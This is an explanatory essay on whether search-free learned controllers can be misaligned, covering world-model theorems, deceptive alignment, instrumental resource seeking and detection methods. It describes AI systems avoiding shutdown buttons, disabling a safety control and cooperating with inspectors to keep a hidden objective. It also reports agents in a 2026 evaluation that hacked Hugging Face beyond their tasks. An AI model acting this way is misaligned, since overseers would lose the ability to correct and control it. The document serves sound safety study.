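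Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what it means. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its environment stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as inputs arrive. But the interpretation comes partly from the observer, and the beliefs may be trivial. If the heater with constant power happened to keep the room comfortable, an observer could interpret it as having one unchanging belief, that conditions are within the range where it works.

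Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator must store something that can properly be called a model. The regulator has to decide optimally, keep early information until more arrives, and store as little as possible. The later information must also be able to set enough different tasks that, whenever two pieces of early information support different beliefs about the world, at least one task calls for different strategies. The stored information is then equivalent to a full probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given the early information.

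Suppose a robot sees a map of a 10 by 10 grid and must later cross the grid from memory. If it already knows its start and goal and the route takes 18 moves, it can store the route in 36 bits, at 2 bits a move. If it will learn the start and goal only later, almost any wall could matter, so it may need 100 bits, one for each square. The robot may need more memory in the second case because it has to prepare for many possible tasks. A search-free mesa-controller with a single fixed objective might therefore need to store much less than a full model of its environment.

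### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues also depends on variety in an agent's goals, but it is more precise about what counts as a model. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the full state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions available. The agent receives a goal as an input, which may be a series of sub-goals or a choice between several such series. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a series, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

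A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine these estimates, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Longest series of sub-goals | Error limit, at least 90% of best success rate | Error limit, at least 50% of best success rate |
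|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Imagine a lever that releases a coin with probability 0.7. The agent has ten pulls and must commit beforehand to getting either at least k coins or fewer than k. The chance of at least 7 is 65 per cent, and the chance of at least 8 is 38 per cent, so an optimal agent commits to "at least 7" when k is 7 but to "fewer than 8" when k is 8. An observer who sees only this switch can work out that the lever's probability of releasing a coin is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

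Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tried, their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agents did well on average, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer series of sub-goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment.

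A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Even an optimal myopic agent's choices put no useful limits on the probabilities, so it needs no world model. The main theorem also doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one goal, or to the CoinRun agent, which learned to go right and could not take other goals as input.

None of this means that a capable agent has to search. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or any other particular purpose. Their theorem would even apply to a gigantic lookup table that lists the best action for every history and goal. The table doesn't compare options when it runs, but an observer could extract a world model from it by looking up its actions for the right goals. Conversely, a person who tries every code on a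 padlock is searching but doesn't need a model that predicts which code will open it.

The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment, whereas Mikulik was concerned with strange inputs. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a machine's warning light always comes on at the moment its pump stops. An agent can achieve any goal the machine normally allows without knowing which event causes the other. But it needs to know this to predict whether the pump will keep running if someone removes the bulb. An agent could therefore meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem and still fail when its environment changes, whether or not it searches.

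### Improving with frozen weights

Some policies adapt to new situations while they run. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents with memory on bandit problems, in which the slot machines had new payouts each episode. Even with their weights frozen after training, the agents improved during each episode by trying the machines and then settling on a good one. Demski calls this learned ability to learn "mesa-learning", and it may or may not involve search.

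A very simple rule can produce such improvement. Suppose there are two machines, and one pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A policy picks a machine at random, then stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. Its first pull wins half the time. Whichever machine it chose, it has a 90 per cent chance of being at the better one for the next pull, so from then on it wins

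0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time.

The policy goes from 50 to 82 per cent without changing its weights or comparing plans. It only has to remember which machine it used last and whether it won.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the 2022 study of goal misgeneralisation, thought the bandit results were what basic theory predicts. A good bandit policy has to depend on past rewards, just as a good Pong policy has to depend on where the ball is. People call the bandit policy a learning algorithm mainly because researchers have studied bandit problems as learning problems. Shah considered the results almost no evidence that a network's weights encode a search. He did expect any intelligent policy to learn as it ran, and could not see how it would be otherwise.

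One of the research teams had also tested whether its agent planned ahead using a model of its environment, and concluded that it did. Shah's general objection still applies, because good behaviour doesn't reveal the algorithm behind it, and a policy could have stored the same responses in advance.

Demski accepted much of this. He had first called the results significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common, then corrected this to a small amount. But thinking about them still made him expect this kind of alignment problem to occur more often. He had not been very worried about a fixed collection of thermostat-like habits, because it doesn't plan with a world model. But a learned learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and find new ways to act. It might even model its environment when the outer training process doesn't, and that model could include people and the training process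 itself. This raises the possibility of deception, which is part of the question of how dangerous such controllers are.

He also considered why training would produce a second learning process inside the first. If rewards are rare, an inner process could provide its own, more frequent feedback. The outer process might also adjust too slowly. Hubinger added that the outer process can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it, so any learning the agent needs before it acts must happen inside the policy. A commenter suggested that a network's memory can track payouts more easily than small changes to its weights can.

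Demski did not think every case of apparent learning was real learning. A system that predicts the weather may already encode the pattern that rain tends to last, so one rainy day improves its forecast for the next. If the patterns keep changing, a good predictor has to recognise many different ones and begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. Similarly, GPT-3 probably learned arithmetic in training and uses the examples in a prompt only to recognise the task. Demski thought the difference was meaningful but the boundary very fuzzy, and he expected larger systems to move toward more general learning. Another participant thought he was underestimating thermostats, since most reinforcement-learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model.

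The slot machines also show how adaptation can preserve a wrong objective. Suppose a green light came on with every win in training, and the policy learned to stay after a green light and switch without one. In a new episode, one machine pays out 90 per cent of the time but shows the light only 10 per cent of the time, and the other does the reverse. The policy still adapts. After the first pull, it is at the machine with the frequent light 90 per cent of the time, and it wins

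0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time.

The policy has no way to search, but it finds the green light wherever the light is. It would have won half the time by choosing at random.

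## How dangerous can a search-free controller be?

The slot-machine policy that follows the green light can lose a gambler's money but can't do much else. A more effective policy with the wrong objective could do more harm. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that equally effective systems are equally concerning whether or not they search. This argument depends only on what a policy can bring about.

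The clearest example is the control rule u = −0.618(x − x*), which matches a perfect planner. If both have the wrong x*, they reach the same wrong value by the same path and at the same speed.

The argument works only if the two systems are equally effective in the situations where harm is possible, not just on average. Suppose a policy with stored responses succeeds in all of 90 familiar situations and none of 10 unfamiliar ones, while a planner succeeds 90 per cent of the time in both. Each succeeds in 90 situations out of 100 on average. If people try to switch the system off in the unfamiliar situations, the planner is far more dangerous, but the policy with stored responses could do slightly more damage if the familiar situations involve running a power station.

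Demski's argument leaves open whether search-free systems can be as effective as searching ones. The chess network that reached a grandmaster-level rating learned from a search engine's answers, so it doesn't settle the question. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov offers AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, as a highly capable system that he expects very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before acting, though he hasn't measured this.

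Vendrov also doubted that search explains why humans are so much more successful than other species. He preferred the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which attributes this success to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale. The commenter he was answering replied that culture can matter without making search any less useful. Even so, the hypothesis suggests how a system could become effective without searching much, by learning solutions that people have already found. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has plenty of opportunity to do this.

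### Is search the more dangerous method?

Hubinger replied to Barnett's lunar lander example that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would probably need optimisation, though he was quite uncertain. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* similarly contrasts tic-tac-toe with human survival on the savanna, which seems to have benefited from mesa-optimisation.

The best reason for Hubinger's view is that people will try to stop a system that is doing serious harm, so it will meet obstacles that never came up in training. A stored response works only if the new obstacle resembles one from training, whereas a system that searches can look for a way around a new type of obstacle if its world model is good enough.

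Vendrov's view seems almost the opposite. His intuition was that search processes are more brittle than control processes of the same capability, and more likely to misgeneralise catastrophically. He said it was unclear how true this is, and that both "could be lethal" at the limit of capability.

Vendrov doesn't give a mechanism, but one possibility is that a search considers many more plans than a learned policy does. Suppose an objective is slightly wrong, so that one plan in a million scores extremely well but would be disastrous. A search through 5 million plans will find about five of these and choose one. A policy that learned from a few hundred ordinary plans will probably never produce one. This makes the two views compatible, because search can make a system better at achieving whatever its objective specifies and, for the same reason, make a mistake in the objective more harmful.

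A search-free policy can inherit the problem if it learned from a search. Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search when it runs alone, but he was less sure how to classify it than he was with AlphaStar. He thought the network might misgeneralise in ways similar to the search whose results it learned to imitate.

He also speculated that an agent trained entirely by gradient descent could be safer in practice than a system that writes programs to solve problems. Human programmers favour explicit search that optimises simple, brittle objectives, and the system's programs would probably do the same. Such programs are easier to read but not always easier to predict. His example is the 3n + 1 procedure, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The procedure takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232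 on the way.

Millidge argued that amortised systems are likely to be much safer overall. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways unrelated to its previous behaviour. A planner might, for example, earn 1 point for each step it spends on its assigned task. It could instead spend four steps disabling a safety control, earning nothing, and then earn 100 points on the fifth. If the planner looks four steps ahead, it compares 4 points with 0 and does its task. If its owners give it enough computation to look five steps ahead, without changing its objective or training, it compares 5 points with 100 and disables the control.

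An amortised policy has no equivalent setting. Its behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network generalises, and Millidge expected it to stay close to what the policy did before. He also expected extra data and computation to bring predictable, diminishing improvements, which would make sudden jumps in ability less likely. If a network's error fell with the tenth root of the amount of data, for example, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Designers could influence such a system through its training data as well as its reward, and Millidge thought they might be able to give it a general, fuzzy notion of human values.

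Millidge's argument assumes that the training data make unsafe behaviour improbable, which designers can't guarantee when a system gathers its own data by trial and error. It also assumes that the network doesn't contain a search. And behaviour that stays close to the past can still be unsafe. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it kept heading for the end of the level, as it had in training. Millidge considered misgeneralisation the main remaining risk. He expected advanced systems to be mostly amortised, with some direct optimisation added, but was highly uncertain about this.

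### Gaining resources and avoiding interruption

Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any objective, because a system with more money, access or time can usually achieve more, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Alignment researchers call such behaviour instrumental and usually explain it as the result of planning, since a planner can work out that resources will help. Demski thought that search-free policies would probably show it too, because it is "a common theme of effective strategies".

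One way this could happen is that training reinforces some habits far more often than others. Suppose an agent trains on 100 different tasks and can improve its chances in every one by collecting money first. After 1,000 episodes, divided evenly among the tasks, it has practised the moves specific to each task in only 10 episodes but has practised collecting money in all 1,000. When it meets a new task, it has no habits specific to that task, but it has a well-practised habit of collecting money, which it can follow without predicting what the money will be useful for.

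The agents that collected useless keys and unnecessary shields behaved much like this, although the researchers didn't check whether the agents used search. Those examples involve small games and harmless resources, so they support Demski's suggestion only weakly.

Developers sometimes encourage intermediate aims on purpose. In a comment under his post, Demski gave the example of an agent that should reach a particular square. Developers may be right to reward it for moving toward the square, even though this creates a slightly different objective and opportunities for perverse behaviour. If each step toward the square earns a point and steps away carry no penalty, an agent can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving.

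Training can also produce a habit of avoiding interruption. Say a delivery robot earns 1 point for arriving, loses 0.01 points for each step and scores 0 if someone stops it on the way. A short corridor takes 10 steps but passes a stop button that people press 30 per cent of the time. A longer corridor takes 12 steps and has no button. The average scores are

short corridor = 0.7 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.63,

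long corridor = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

Training will favour the longer corridor. If the robot trains in many buildings with the buttons in different places, it could learn to avoid any corridor with a button. This rule would steer the robot away from human control in buildings it had never seen, even though the robot had no plan to stay switched on.

But the robot can learn the habit this way only if people press the buttons during training. If nobody did, the short corridor would score 0.90 and the long one 0.88, so training would favour walking straight past the button. A planner with a good world model could predict the effect of a button nobody had pressed. So could a search-free controller that calculates its actions from a world model, but a simple collection of habits couldn't.

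### Which parts of deceptive alignment need search?

A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training to keep its own objective and act on it later. Suppose a heating system has a stored target of 15 degrees, but its owners want 20. Inspectors visit every day for 10 days, then leave the system alone for 100. If the room isn't at 20 on even one day of the inspection, they permanently reset the target. The inspection corresponds to training, and the reset to a change in the network's weights.

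The system does much better by its original target of 15 degrees if it cooperates during the inspection. If it holds the room at 15 on the first day, the inspectors reset it to 20, and the room is 5 degrees off that target for the remaining 109 days, a total error of 545 degree-days. If it holds the room at 20 for the 10-day inspection and then returns to 15, the error is only 50 degree-days.

Demski lists five conditions in Hubinger's notion of deceptive alignment, and they depend on search to different degrees:

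1. The system contains an inner optimiser. Hubinger means a mesa-searcher, so this condition requires search by definition, but Demski points out that other definitions of an inner optimiser could take its place.
2. Its objective differs from the training objective. A stored target of 15 degrees is enough for this.
3. Its objective extends across many rounds of training. Present actions must therefore depend on later results, but the system need not compare those results when it acts. The multiplier 0.618 in the control rule already takes every later step into account, because the optimisation that produced it did.
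4. It understands the training process and its own place in it. This requires knowledge, which a system can have without searching. A language model could learn a good deal about AI training just by learning to predict text on the subject.
5. It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective. A planner could discover the benefit of doing so by comparing 545 with 50. In this example, the comparison also reduces to a simple rule, which is to cooperate if more than one day without inspectors will follow.

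The fifth condition is the hardest to meet without search. Training tests the heating system only while the inspectors are there, so it doesn't favor the rule over a plain habit of holding the room at 20. A planner could work out the rule with skills it had learned for other purposes. To do the same, a search-free system would need a general ability to calculate what to do from its objective and its knowledge of the world.

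Demski's 2021 argument concerns this ability. If a search-free system keeps its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world, as in the farmer's calculation, training could improve the heating system's score in two ways. It could change the stored 15 to 20, or it could leave the 15 alone and improve the system's knowledge of the inspectors until the system cooperates with them. Either change would bring the room to 20 during the inspection. Demski called the separation between the two kinds of knowledge a critical ingredient of deceptive agents.

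Two years earlier, in *Selection vs Control*, he had been more reassuring. He thought a system like a thermostat or a plant might optimise powerfully for something and become severely misaligned, "but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns". In a treacherous turn, a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour. He added that nobody understood mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about such claims.

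The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the 2019 remark concerns explicit planning, and a thermostat lacks the knowledge that the 2021 argument requires. But if a search-free controller has a separate objective and a detailed world model, the later argument makes it unsafe to assume that the controller would misbehave openly as soon as its objective diverged from the intended one. The argument doesn't show that training would produce a system that meets all five conditions.

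Adam Shimi thought training would reinforce deception only in a model that was already fairly good at it. He compared this to friends of his who lie too badly for it to be worth trying. If a model is only slightly deceptive, a small change to its weights might improve its score and make it less deceptive. A planner might avoid this problem by working out a complete deception at once, but a controller made up of habits would have to develop deception through steps that each improved its score.

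A system can also turn on its users without meeting Hubinger's conditions. A network can store a harmful response that appears only with a particular trigger, so a sudden change in behaviour is not evidence of a plan. Demski noted that a treacherous turn, defined purely by behaviour, is the same as competently pursuing a different objective in a new context. One of his commenters preferred to reserve "deception" for something more deliberate, and compared GPT-3's imitation of its prompts to a chameleon turning green on a green background. The distinction matters for predicting what a system will do next, but a stored response can still do serious harm.

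### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

A controller's power depends partly on what it is connected to. A commenter on Demski's post gave the example of malware that hijacks internet-connected thermostats and adds them to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. He suggested treating effectiveness as a property of the whole system, not of its parts. Two aircraft accidents show how much harm a very simple controller can do when it controls something powerful.

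The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS, so the 737 MAX accidents are not evidence of what training produces.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes MCAS's original rule. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. If one sensor's reading of the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they used them, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

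On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew corrected it. The crew lowered the flaps for a while, and after they raised them again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

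KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the crew lost control of the aircraft's altitude. The captain had kept it under control by holding the stabiliser setting above 5 units. As he handed over to the first officer, MCAS acted for 8 seconds and moved the setting from 5.4 to 3.4. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further MCAS activations, the crew were pulling on the control column with up to 46 kilograms of force while the aircraft continued to descend.

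This was the same problem as in the heated room with the faulty sensor, but with fatal consequences. The rule opposed an error that didn't exist. The false reading stayed high even as the nose came down, so MCAS kept acting. It overcame the pilots' corrections without representing the pilots or what they were trying to do.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. According to preliminary evidence that the NTSB used, the crew appear to have disconnected the stabiliser motor after two automatic movements, but the aircraft still tended to pitch down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The motor seems to have been working again shortly before the crash. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

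Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unintended movement of the stabiliser contributed to the danger. Its simulator tests reproduced this movement, but not the faulty sensor or the other alarms the sensor would set off. KNKT also found that the flight manuals and training did not mention MCAS. According to Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

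These accidents count against a strong reading of Hubinger's claim. MCAS had no robust capabilities, yet it contributed to the deaths of 346 people because it was effective in one situation that its designers had misjudged. But it could not respond to a new obstacle. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, the captain disconnected the stabiliser motor, leaving MCAS with no way to push the nose down, and the crew flew safely to their destination. If "serious risk" means a system that keeps pursuing its objective while people look for ways to stop it, the accidents do little to weaken Hubinger's claim.

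### Agents that reason in writing

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the risk Hubinger had in mind. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that the agents reasoned explicitly in writing about how to achieve their aims, even when they recognised that an action was outside their assigned tasks.

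This supports the view that systems that can reason about new obstacles are harder to contain than fixed rules. MCAS could only repeat one movement, whereas an agent that reasons about its aims can try something else when its first approach fails. But MCAS was involved in far more deaths because it had direct control over passenger aircraft. Two cases this different can't show how often either type of system will cause harm, and neither is a confirmed example of a mesa-controller.

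The agents' written reasoning also doesn't show how their networks produced each step. Like the purchasing assistant that always listed the same three suppliers, an agent might reason carefully within limits set by a stored habit, such as pursuing a passing score by any available means.

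## How can such a controller be detected and corrected?

Researchers can't tell from good behaviour in training whether a policy searches, plans from a formula or repeats stored responses. They have to change something and watch what the policy does, or look inside the network.

### More time, a new wall, a new goal

Giving a policy more time to choose a move, say ten seconds instead of one, provides only weak evidence about whether it searches. A planner can use the extra time to examine more plans, while a lookup table gives the same answer as before. But Newton's method also gets more accurate with every step, without choosing among its guesses. The Sokoban network solved more levels when it had extra thinking steps, which by itself showed only that building a plan took time. A lack of improvement is also weak evidence, because a network might run a short search inside a single pass that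 no one can lengthen.

If a new wall is added to the open grid, both the stored table and the rule that compares rows and columns fail. Breadth-first search finds a way round if its map includes the wall, but so does a robot that simply keeps one hand on the wall. A long dead end is a better test, because the wall-follower has to walk into it and out again, while a planner with a map can avoid it from the start. Even a policy that avoids the dead end may not be planning, since it may have learned to recognise dead ends by their shape.

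| Test | Result that suggests search | How a policy without search could do the same | How a searching policy could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing time | Better choices | It refines one answer step by step | Its search has a fixed length |
| New obstacle | It finds a way round | It follows a general rule, such as hugging the wall | Its world model lacks the obstacle |
| Changed goal | It pursues the new goal at once | It uses a formula with a replaceable target | Its objective is fixed, or its rules of thumb suit only the old goal |
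| Inspection of the network | Several candidates with scores, and changing a score changes the choice | It represents alternatives but chooses by other means | Researchers don't recognise the candidates or scores |

Inspection is the only test that directly checks for the comparison. The other tests measure flexibility, which may matter more for predicting what the policy will do.

### Rats and devalued pellets

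Psychologists had a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because past rewards have built a habit of pressing whenever the lever is there. While the rat is hungry, the two look the same. Outcome devaluation separates them in three stages:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions it refuses them.
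3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

The experimenters have to withhold the pellets in the last stage, because a rat that received them could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less without this experience, its pressing depends on how much it currently values the pellets. If it keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat, the pressing is a habit.

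Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran such an experiment in 1981 with two kinds of pellet, one that rats earned by pressing and one that they received whether or not they pressed. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned kind pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free kind, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The following year, Adams reported that devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but had little effect after 500. Practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. This effect of long practice has been harder to reproduce in people, and a 2018 paper reported five failed attempts.

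Passing a devaluation test does not require search. Imagine a policy that sets its rate of pressing by a formula:

presses per hour = 100 × (chance that a press yields a pellet) × (current value of a pellet).

With a chance of 0.5 and a value of 1, the policy presses 50 times an hour. If the value falls to 0.1, it presses 5 times. It responds to devaluation immediately, using two multiplications and without comparing options. The test therefore detects whether a policy is retargetable. A heater with a dial passes, and the grid table for one fixed goal fails.

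Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through small grids one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went toward the key. The model was much less drawn to keys than the agent that collected every key in the keys-and-chests maze, and it still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs. But the test shows that a model can sometimes pursue an intermediate aim after that aim has stopped being useful.

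### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to calculate from a system's behaviour how likely it is to be an "agent" pursuing an objective or a "device" following a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues made this comparison for paths in a grid.

Suppose an object on a grid makes ten moves, all toward the top-right corner. Two of the four possible directions lead toward that corner, so a device that moves at random would do this about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that heads for the corner but moves at random a tenth of the time would do it 60 per cent of the time. But the rule "always go up or right" explains the path at least as well, so an observer has to start the object on different sides of its supposed target to tell these explanations apart.

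MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two descriptions with a score. They ask how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions, compared with guessing at random. The hypothesis allows for any level of competence and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the system. For one decision, the score is

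average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of possible actions)],

at whichever level of competence predicts best. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is also 80 per cent, and the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

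That last property can mislead anyone testing a policy like the lunar lander. In training, red paint and flags are always together, so a lander that always steers to the paint scores 0.69 for both goals. If a tester always puts the paint on the opposite side from the flags, the lander still scores 0.69 for both, because it now avoids the flags perfectly. The tester can distinguish the two goals by placing paint and flags independently, because the lander then scores 0.69 for paint and zero for flags.

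The score doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it is suitable for controllers that don't search. But it covers only the situations in which the tester observed the policy and the goals the tester thought of. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a policy strongly directed at a goal nobody measured may get a misleadingly low score. The score can also be misleadingly high, because a flexible enough set of goals makes any policy with fixed responses look perfectly directed at taking the actions it takes.

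A low score can also mean that a system lacks skill. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this by measuring an agent's abilities on the parts of a task, then comparing its results on the whole task with the best those abilities allow. If an agent can do each of three steps correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would complete the task 51 per cent of the time by using its full ability. A success rate of 50 per cent therefore suggests limited ability, while 20 per cent suggests that the agent isn't using all the ability it has. Arghal and colleagues summarise the results as showing that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance.

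Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Whether a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger depends on how the observer defines the goals. They conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This objection matters less for a practical test, because a tester can establish that a lander goes to red paint and not to flags without deciding whether it "wants" paint. But the lander might also go to orange paint, and no finite set of tests will settle every such question.

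Because behavioural tests have limits, Arghal and colleagues also probed the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids. The model became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more crowded with walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. A planner could use such a map and plan, but finding them doesn't show that the model compared plans.

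*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates an AI system's intentionality, with levels meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk. The lowest level on its scale for purpose is for purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. A heater and cooler that together hold a room at 20 degrees, though neither stores that number, would presumably belong there. They still control the temperature reliably, so regulators would be unwise to treat the lowest level as evidence that a system can't steer toward a harmful outcome.

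### Inside a maze-solving network

The most detailed attempt to find and change a goal inside a misdirected policy is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

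To separate the two goals, the researchers looked for mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They discarded mazes without one and mazes with the cheese in the old region, because neither kind would reveal much. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would do so: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

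It would be odd for a planner to use the straight-line distance to the cheese, since only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets there. The effect of this distance suggests that nearby cheese attracts the mouse even when the route is long. Mini and colleagues were more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps, and leaving it out reduced the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent.

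About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of values that corresponds roughly to the maze. They tested the channels in several ways:

- They replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent.
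- They removed the cheese and raised a single value, out of 32,768 at that layer, to mark a square of their choice. The mouse often went to that part of the maze.
- They recorded the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, and subtracted it. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese.

The 40 per cent is low partly because the old and new positions of the cheese sometimes call for the same move. But the 11 per cent shows that the channels also carry other information. The gap was narrower when Mini and colleagues averaged the changes over every square of 30 mazes. The action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when the cheese moved and by 0.88 per cent when it stayed in place.

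The researchers measured how well the single edit worked by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. These are probabilities per move, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path without deviating only 1.3 per cent of the time, or 2.6 per cent at 0.695, though it could still wander and arrive later. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target, and putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

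The researchers also calculated a "top-right" pattern. Adding it drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse any less likely to go there. This result is more worrying for anyone trying to correct a misdirected policy, because the method could weaken the goal the designers wanted and strengthen the one they didn't, but failed to remove the unwanted goal.

Mini and colleagues neither found a search process in the network nor ruled one out, but their edits still worked. Researchers can partly redirect a policy if they find and change a value that represents its target, just as someone can change x* in the rule u = −0.618(x − x*) without knowing where the 0.618 came from.

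### Proposals that need a search

Some plans for correcting AI systems assume much more about how the systems work. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept of the desired goal, such as the user's intention, and its general-purpose search, then connect the two. This would prevent a mismatched mesa-objective because people would set the objective directly. They would still have to choose a good one, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He also expects they would need to repeat the procedure during training, before a misaligned system could develop.

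The plan assumes that the network contains a usable concept of the target and a search whose objective can be replaced. Rohin Shah replied that the assumption about search will probably be false in the systems that matter. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. Training also selects strongly for efficient computation, and a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't examine 10^100 plans. It might examine ten or a million, but then generating those plans is most of the work. Replacing the objective of the purchasing assistant that always lists the same three suppliers would only make it choose a different supplier from the same list.

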